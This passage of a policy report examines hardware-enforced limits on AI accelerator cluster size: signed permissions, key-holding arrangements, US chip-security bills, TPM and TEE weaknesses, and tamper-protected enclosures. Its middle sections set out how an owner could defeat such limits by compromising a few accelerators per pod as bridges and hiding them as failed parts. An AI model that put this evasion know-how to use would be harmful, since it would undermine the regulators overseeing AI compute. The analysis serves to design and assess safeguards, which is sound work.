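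Alternatively, the authority can sign a swap, which removes one accelerator from the list and adds another. The new accelerator sends a report, and all the others install the new list and change the group key. The key has to change because the removed accelerator may still work. Accelerators that the owner falsely reports as broken could still exchange data with each other until their old permission expired, but not with the updated group. The authority should investigate an owner who reports far more failures than others.

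Full re-enrolment repeats the whole group protocol. It gives the authority a fresh report from every accelerator, but closes all the links while it runs. If each run takes one minute, a group of 1,024 accelerators loses about eight minutes per month, and a cluster of 100,000 loses more than 12 hours.

| Method | Contact with the authority at each failure | Cost to the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
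| Spares on the list | None | About 1% to 2% of the permitted accelerators stand idle | They may run out |
| Signed swap | One new report | A new list and key for the whole group | False reports of failure |
| Full re-enrolment | A report from every accelerator | All links close for a time | Too disruptive for very large clusters |

It would be sensible to cover ordinary failures with spares, use signed swaps if the spares run out, and re-enrol the group at each renewal. If the accelerators depend on a TPM's counter, a failed TPM also disables all eight accelerators in its server until the authority approves a new pairing.

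### When the authority cannot be reached

An accelerator cannot distinguish a failure of the authority's servers from the owner unplugging the network cable. If it keeps its links open after a permission expires, the owner can escape the limit by cutting off contact, but if it closes them, a technical fault or a cyberattack on the authority could stop thousands of legitimate jobs.

The authority can allow for outages by renewing permissions early, but the longer a permission lasts, the more computing an owner can do after the authority decides to withdraw it. At the speed of the Llama run, 1,024 H100s perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the threshold in three days and perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30. Large clusters therefore need much shorter permissions than small ones, and a more reliable connection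 to the authority.

The best compromise is for accelerators to fall back to a small cluster when the larger permission expires. Each accelerator could have a permanent permission for a small group, such as the eight on its board. The manufacturer would have to fix these groups in advance and keep them closed so that the owner could not chain them together. The group of 1,024 would then become 128 separate groups of eight, which could run smaller jobs but not large training runs.

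Eight chips may be too few for some users. Eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter, so a company that served this model to customers would have to shut the service down. Sixteen could hold it, but a larger fallback also gives a hostile owner more computing power, especially if the small groups can exchange results through their host processors.

### Who holds the signing key

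The manufacturer could sign permissions most easily, because it already signs firmware and knows which accelerators it has made. But Petrie advises against letting the manufacturer decide who gets permission, since refusing a customer could bring it bad publicity. Under his proposal, a regulator would sign the licences and the manufacturer's servers would only distribute them. A government has less commercial interest than the manufacturer in granting permission, but it could refuse renewals to put pressure on foreign companies in an unrelated dispute.

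Several parties can share control by each holding a separate key. If a permission needs signatures from m of n parties, a thief must steal m keys to forge one, and n − m + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign:

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a permission | Refusals needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from two of three parties is a reasonable choice when the parties distrust each other, because no party can grant or block permission alone. Requiring all three signatures makes forgery harder but gives each party a veto over every cluster.

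A thief with enough keys could sign a list of 100,000 accelerators, and every accelerator on it would accept the list as genuine. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the regulator can replace a stolen key only through a firmware update, which owners with forged permissions would not install.

Sharing the permission key achieves little if the manufacturer alone can sign firmware. Anyone with the firmware key could remove the limit or add a hidden way to shut accelerators down. The parties that share the permission key would therefore also have to approve firmware, or at least inspect each version before the accelerators accept it.

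### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on security features in AI chips, targets smuggling. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

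*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a detailed version in June. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent abroad. Regular audits at the customer's site would qualify, as would statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. So would a location check, in which the chip exchanges messages with a trusted server at a known place.

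This version does not require a cluster limit. It does not direct the Department to require features that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also excludes network switch chips and all products inside the United States. The Department would later have to study stronger methods, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could require some of them, which might allow it to require a cluster limit. Eastland reports that the bill changed little before it was included in the defence package, and describes its requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

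Other measures control sales or the use of computing power. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that sets two thresholds for the power of a chip, one for requiring a licence and one for banning exports to countries of concern. The AI Overwatch Act, also in the defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-level accelerators to China for at least 18 months.

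A Bureau of Industry and Security rule from November 2026 comes closer to a legal limit on cluster size. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Accelerators already installed can also come under the rule if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The accelerators do not enforce the threshold, so suppliers and data centres have to enforce it by checking their customers.

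### Nvidia, China and the bill's supporters

The industry's main technical objection is that tracking may not work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

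Nvidia has objected more strongly to remote shutdown. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its security chief David Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features, had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

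Supporters reply that the United States needs a way to find out where its exported chips end up. FDD Action argues in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would make existing export controls more effective against smuggling to China. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable location reports could benefit manufacturers, because the government would have less reason to extend controls to countries that smugglers use as transit points. Huizenga's text could also benefit them by requiring the Department to consider looser export rules for products with the new mechanisms.

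Some supporters consider the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, compares the March version with the original from May 2025 and finds that the deadline for basic mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law took effect. Rehman also warns that owners could hide evidence before "periodic" inspections if they knew the dates. Huizenga's June text is weaker still on one point, because it allows a rule on reporting suspected diversion where the March version required one.

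The assurances about kill switches would not apply to a cluster limit, which has to restrict what an accelerator can do. An authority that can refuse to renew a permission can shut down a large training run, even if every accelerator still works on its own. China would have the same reason to object if the United States held the key. Joint signatures and a permanent permission for small clusters would reduce the authority's power, but buyers would also need a way to check that the firmware contained no hidden kill switch.

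TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 November 2026 and describes an open-source program that collects data from each server, with signed attestation on Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also measures how links perform across servers, but cannot disable an accelerator or change its behaviour. This data might help an authority estimate the size of a cluster, but customers install and manage the program themselves and could leave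 it off servers they wanted to hide.

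## Protection against an owner who holds the hardware

Permissions and member lists limit a cluster only if the owner cannot extract keys from the accelerators or change how the accelerators behave. This is much harder to guarantee when the owner can take an accelerator out of its rack and keep it in a laboratory for a year.

### The owner as the attacker

A TPM's designers could assume that the owner would cooperate by installing updates, reporting break-ins and replacing faulty parts. An owner who wants to exceed a cluster limit has reason to do the opposite, and can keep old firmware because it has a useful flaw, pay specialists to look for more flaws, and destroy spare accelerators while practising attacks.

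The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how to protect valuable AI models from theft, with measures such as shielded racks, entrances that stop a second person from slipping in behind the first, and accelerators that keep a model secret even under physical attack. An owner who fears theft will pay for these measures and post guards, but one who is evading a cluster limit can let the attackers in and give them the keys to the racks.

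Confidential computing comes closer to what a cluster limit needs because it treats the machine's operator as a possible attacker, but it protects mainly against the operator's software. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

Ansari divides attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting will mostly tamper with firmware, disguise its workloads or look for mistakes in the licence check. Signed firmware and secure boot, which the H100 already has, can stop much of this. Well-funded criminals and other non-state groups in a permissive country can also physically attack selected chips with equipment that anyone can buy. States can open and alter individual chips in their laboratories, and might also plant a back door during design or manufacture. A back door would affect a whole production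 run, and Ansari considers it the more serious danger.

O'Gara and colleagues classify attackers by how much they spend and how much they fear discovery, a division taken from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. "Minimally adversarial" owners spend little and strongly fear being caught. "Covertly adversarial" owners spend heavily but still want to hide what they do, while "openly adversarial" owners do not care who finds out. A company under domestic law usually has to act covertly, with few people, because any of them might talk. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees helped the company's cars cheat in emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert effort, and thousands if it openly broke a treaty.

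### The security record

Researchers have been finding weaknesses in TPMs and in the TEEs of server processors for years. The main types of weakness differ in how close an attacker has to get to the hardware and in whether the manufacturer can repair the damage.

| Weakness | Access needed | Loss | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty key generation in one maker's TPMs (2017) | Only the public key | Private keys, one at a time, across a product line | Yes, but affected keys need replacing |
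| Timing leaks when some TPMs sign (2019) | Software on the machine, sometimes only a network connection | One TPM's signing key | Yes |
| Errors in the TPM reference code (2023) | Software on the machine | Potentially one TPM's secrets | Yes |
| Exposed wires between a discrete TPM and its host | Physical | Secrets that the TPM releases to that server | Partly, by encrypting the connection |
| Physical weakness in a firmware TPM (2023) | A few hours with the machine | All of one TPM's secrets | Not completely |
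| Leaks from processor TEEs through software (since 2018) | Software on the host | Protected data, sometimes an attestation key | Mostly |
| Physical weakness in the memory protection of server TEEs (2025–2026) | Physical, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Protected data, sometimes an attestation key | No |

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 findings with advisories saying that their TEEs are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. Nvidia, whose protected mode relies on a TEE in the host processor, said that physical controls reduce the risk. In January 2026, AMD published an advisory about a flaw that a hostile administrator could exploit through software. AMD could fix this flaw with an update.

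Vendors can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their threat models when customers rent machines in a guarded data centre, but these attacks matter most for a cluster limit because the owner holds the hardware. If an attacker obtains an attestation key, a cloud customer might send data to an unprotected machine, whereas a licensing authority might accept reports from an accelerator that ignores the limit or does not exist.

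Most of these attacks expose one device at a time, so the attacker has to repeat the work on each. But if the maker gave every accelerator the same private key, extracting it from one would compromise the whole product line, and a stolen firmware-signing key would have a similar effect. The authority can respond to a firmware flaw by refusing permissions to accelerators that still run the old version, but a flaw in the circuits remains until the owner replaces the chip.

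Researchers have published fewer findings about accelerators themselves, but this is weak evidence that accelerators are secure. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who infer secrets from its power use or electromagnetic emissions. It adds that independent researchers have difficulty studying the hardware because the designs are not public.

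### What a certificate covers

Many TPMs are certified under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, or Common Criteria, an international scheme. Of the four FIPS 140 levels, level 1 requires little physical protection, level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and level 3 requires stronger barriers and the erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover. At level 4, the module must detect intrusion from any direction and stay secure under abnormal voltages and temperatures. Discrete TPMs commonly reach level 1 or 2 overall, sometimes with a higher rating for physical security alone. Common Criteria testers assess whether a product resists an attacker with a defined amount of skill, time and equipment.

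A certificate applies to particular versions of the TPM's hardware and firmware. It does not cover the wires to the host processor, the server's firmware or the accelerators, or show that the TPM is still in the right server. A certified TPM can also have undiscovered flaws, since some of the TPMs with the 2017 and 2019 weaknesses had certificates. For AI hardware, O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending FIPS levels 3 and 4 with tests for leaking emissions and requirements specific to high-performance chips.

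### A few accelerators as bridges

If every accelerator needs its own licence to compute, the owner has to defeat the protection on each one they want to use without a licence. The owner can get around a limit on clusters by compromising far fewer accelerators, because a compromised accelerator can serve as one of the bridges between pods that O'Gara and colleagues warn about. The other accelerators would still exchange data only with the approved partners on their member lists, but one of those partners would secretly pass the data to another pod.

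Suppose that an owner has 390 pods of 256 H100s, almost 100,000 in all, and each pod may send only 1 megabit per second to the outside. The owner compromises some accelerators in each pod, and each of these sends data out through an ordinary network card at 50 gigabytes per second. For the model with 1 trillion parameters, computing takes about 8 seconds per training step, and each exchange sends 4 terabytes out of every pod:

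| Compromised accelerators per pod | Total compromised | Communication per step, exchanging every step | Communication per step, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 days | 18 hours |
| 1 | 390 (0.4%) | 80 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 8 | 3,120 (3.1%) | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

One bridge per pod would let low-communication training run at almost full speed under the strictest proposed limit, and eight per pod would make even standard training practical. If compromising an accelerator cost $10,000 (an illustrative figure), compromising 390 of them to serve as bridges would cost $3.9 million, while defeating a licence on every accelerator would cost about $1 billion.

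Altering a few hundred chips could be enough to defeat a cluster limit, which weakens Ansari's argument that even a state could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one. His argument may still hold for licences for individual accelerators.

Giving every device its own key limits the damage, because a key taken from one accelerator cannot be used to impersonate another. If the owner copies the key into several devices, the authority may notice the same identity in two groups. But a bridge can use its own identity in its own group, so its reports would look normal.

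The authority can revoke a compromised accelerator by leaving it off the next member list, if it knows which one is compromised. If a flaw affects a whole product line, revoking every accelerator of that type would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

Bandwidth limits on each link help if honest devices enforce them, because a bridge that bypasses its own meter cannot switch off its partners' meters. However, strict limits between partners inside a pod would also slow ordinary training. A second meter on the pod's outside connection would be less disruptive, and the owner would have to defeat that meter as well or lay a hidden cable around it.

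Inspectors could look for altered accelerators and hidden cables, but rare bridges are hard to find by sampling. If a fraction f of the accelerators are compromised and an examination always reveals it, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen accelerators is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 390 bridges, inspecting 100 accelerators gives a 32% chance of finding a bridge, and a 95% chance requires inspecting about 770. If the owner had altered all the accelerators to evade individual licences, inspecting one would be enough to find an alteration.

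Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner might also hide the bridges from inspectors by reporting them as lost. At the higher failure rate from Meta's Llama run, a cluster of this size would replace about 750 accelerators per month, so 390 missing ones might not seem suspicious. The authority would therefore have to collect the broken parts and immediately remove any missing accelerator from its group.

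### Evidence, resistance and response

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of physical protection:

- **Tamper-evident** protection does not prevent an attack but lets an inspector quickly and cheaply see that one has happened. A seal that nobody can remove and replace unnoticed is an example.
- **Tamper-resistant** protection makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, though not for all.
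- **Tamper-responsive** protection detects an attack and reacts, for example by deleting keys.

Hardware is "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker could succeed with the skills and money available to them. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone can perfectly guarantee this. Some attacks are becoming easier because the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper. But chips are also becoming more complex, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit and for an inspector to find a hidden back door.

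An enclosure that detects tampering can respond by erasing keys or disabling the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes wiping all secrets, including the key that signs reports, and optionally blowing fuses that make the accelerator permanently inoperable. An accelerator without its keys cannot rejoin an approved group, but an owner who had learned to run accelerators without keys could still build a cluster from them. Permanent disablement therefore protects better against an open violation.

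Another option is to derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes its properties and destroys the key, even when the power is off. The key can then encrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that one leaked copy of that firmware could unlock many accelerators. They also warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

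### Why accelerators are hard to enclose

Protected enclosures are well established for smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices protect keys and perform cryptography, whereas an enclosure for a B200 accelerator would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

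Heat from the chips has to leave the enclosure. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal-coated foam so that nobody could see or reach straight through. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. A thin barrier directly on the chip would avoid the need for openings, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well.

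Data cables also need openings in the enclosure. An enclosure around a single chip has to let through all the traffic on the chip's direct links. An enclosure around a whole rack can keep most of the fast cables inside, but it has a larger surface to protect, and one successful break-in exposes many accelerators.

Large enclosures also make repairs more difficult. At a failure rate of 0.75% per month, an accelerator has about a 9% chance of failing within a year. Over the same period, an enclosure with eight accelerators has a 51% chance of at least one failure, and about six would fail in a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spares so that the enclosure can stay closed. Spares are easier to use in a rack whose accelerators connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. The alternative is to let technicians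 open the enclosure under supervision, though an owner could use a repair as cover for tampering.

False alarms would also be a problem. If each of 100,000 individually enclosed accelerators averaged one false alarm per century, the cluster would have almost three per day. An alarm that only erased keys would require the accelerator to be enrolled again, but one that blew fuses would destroy it. The sensors also need a power source that works during shipping and power cuts, such as a battery, because otherwise the owner could open the enclosure then without triggering an alarm.

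*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports one of the few relevant tests of tamper detection on a working server. The researchers sent radio waves through the case and looked for changes when they pushed metal needles through small holes in the lid. They used an empty metal box and a Dell server with two ordinary processors, whose workload they could vary to change the temperature rapidly. Testing on a running server is useful because fans and heat can disturb the radio signal. But this server gave off much less heat than a modern AI server, and Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests had used only metal probes. O'Gara and colleagues conclude more generally that existing protections still need extensive testing on high-performance AI chips.

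### Inspections and unsupervised exports

Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leaves evidence when a state attacks its own chips. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material but cannot physically stop a country from diverting it. CNAS also says tamper evidence may be enough where occasional inspections are possible.

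Inspectors could start with simple checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that counting accelerators and checking their identifiers would be feasible in less than a year, and joint monitoring of everything entering or leaving a data centre in less than two. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to accelerators would take two to ten person-years of work. They acknowledge that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but consider it difficult to do this unnoticed across a large part of a data centre. This is less reassuring for a cluster limit, since tampering with one accelerator per pod may be enough to defeat it.

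Guarding the building can compensate for some weaknesses in the chips. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that guards and inspectors ensure devices are correctly wired and installed, without examining the silicon in depth. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access.

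Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that does not rely on any chip that both sides must trust. It would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and use passive optical splitters so that each side can check what the other receives. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a hash and have a separate facility check it. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

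The design is meant to stop an owner from sending out the results of undeclared work, not to prevent the work itself. It would miss a hidden connection between two pods in the same building, because that traffic never leaves the building. Additional taps between the pods could detect it, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Both approaches therefore need someone to check the building for hidden connections.

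An annual inspection could also discover the bridges months after the owner had finished the model, since 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. The risk of discovery may deter a company that fears prosecution or a state that values a treaty, but not an owner willing to violate the limit openly.

Tamper evidence achieves very little on accelerators exported without inspection rights, because nobody will see it. An owner with unlimited time can also study a chip until they can copy its design or extract its secrets, according to a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025). Accelerators that nobody can inspect would have to respond to tampering themselves, and remote checks would have to reveal any that had stopped reporting.

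CNAS proposes introducing protection in stages, starting with firmware for risky exports, then adding tamper evidence, and eventually making chips secure enough to reduce the need for inspections. It also recommends that the government pay outside researchers to find flaws. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. Until that cost is known, an authority should not rely on a hardware cluster limit to restrain a state whose data centres it cannot inspect.
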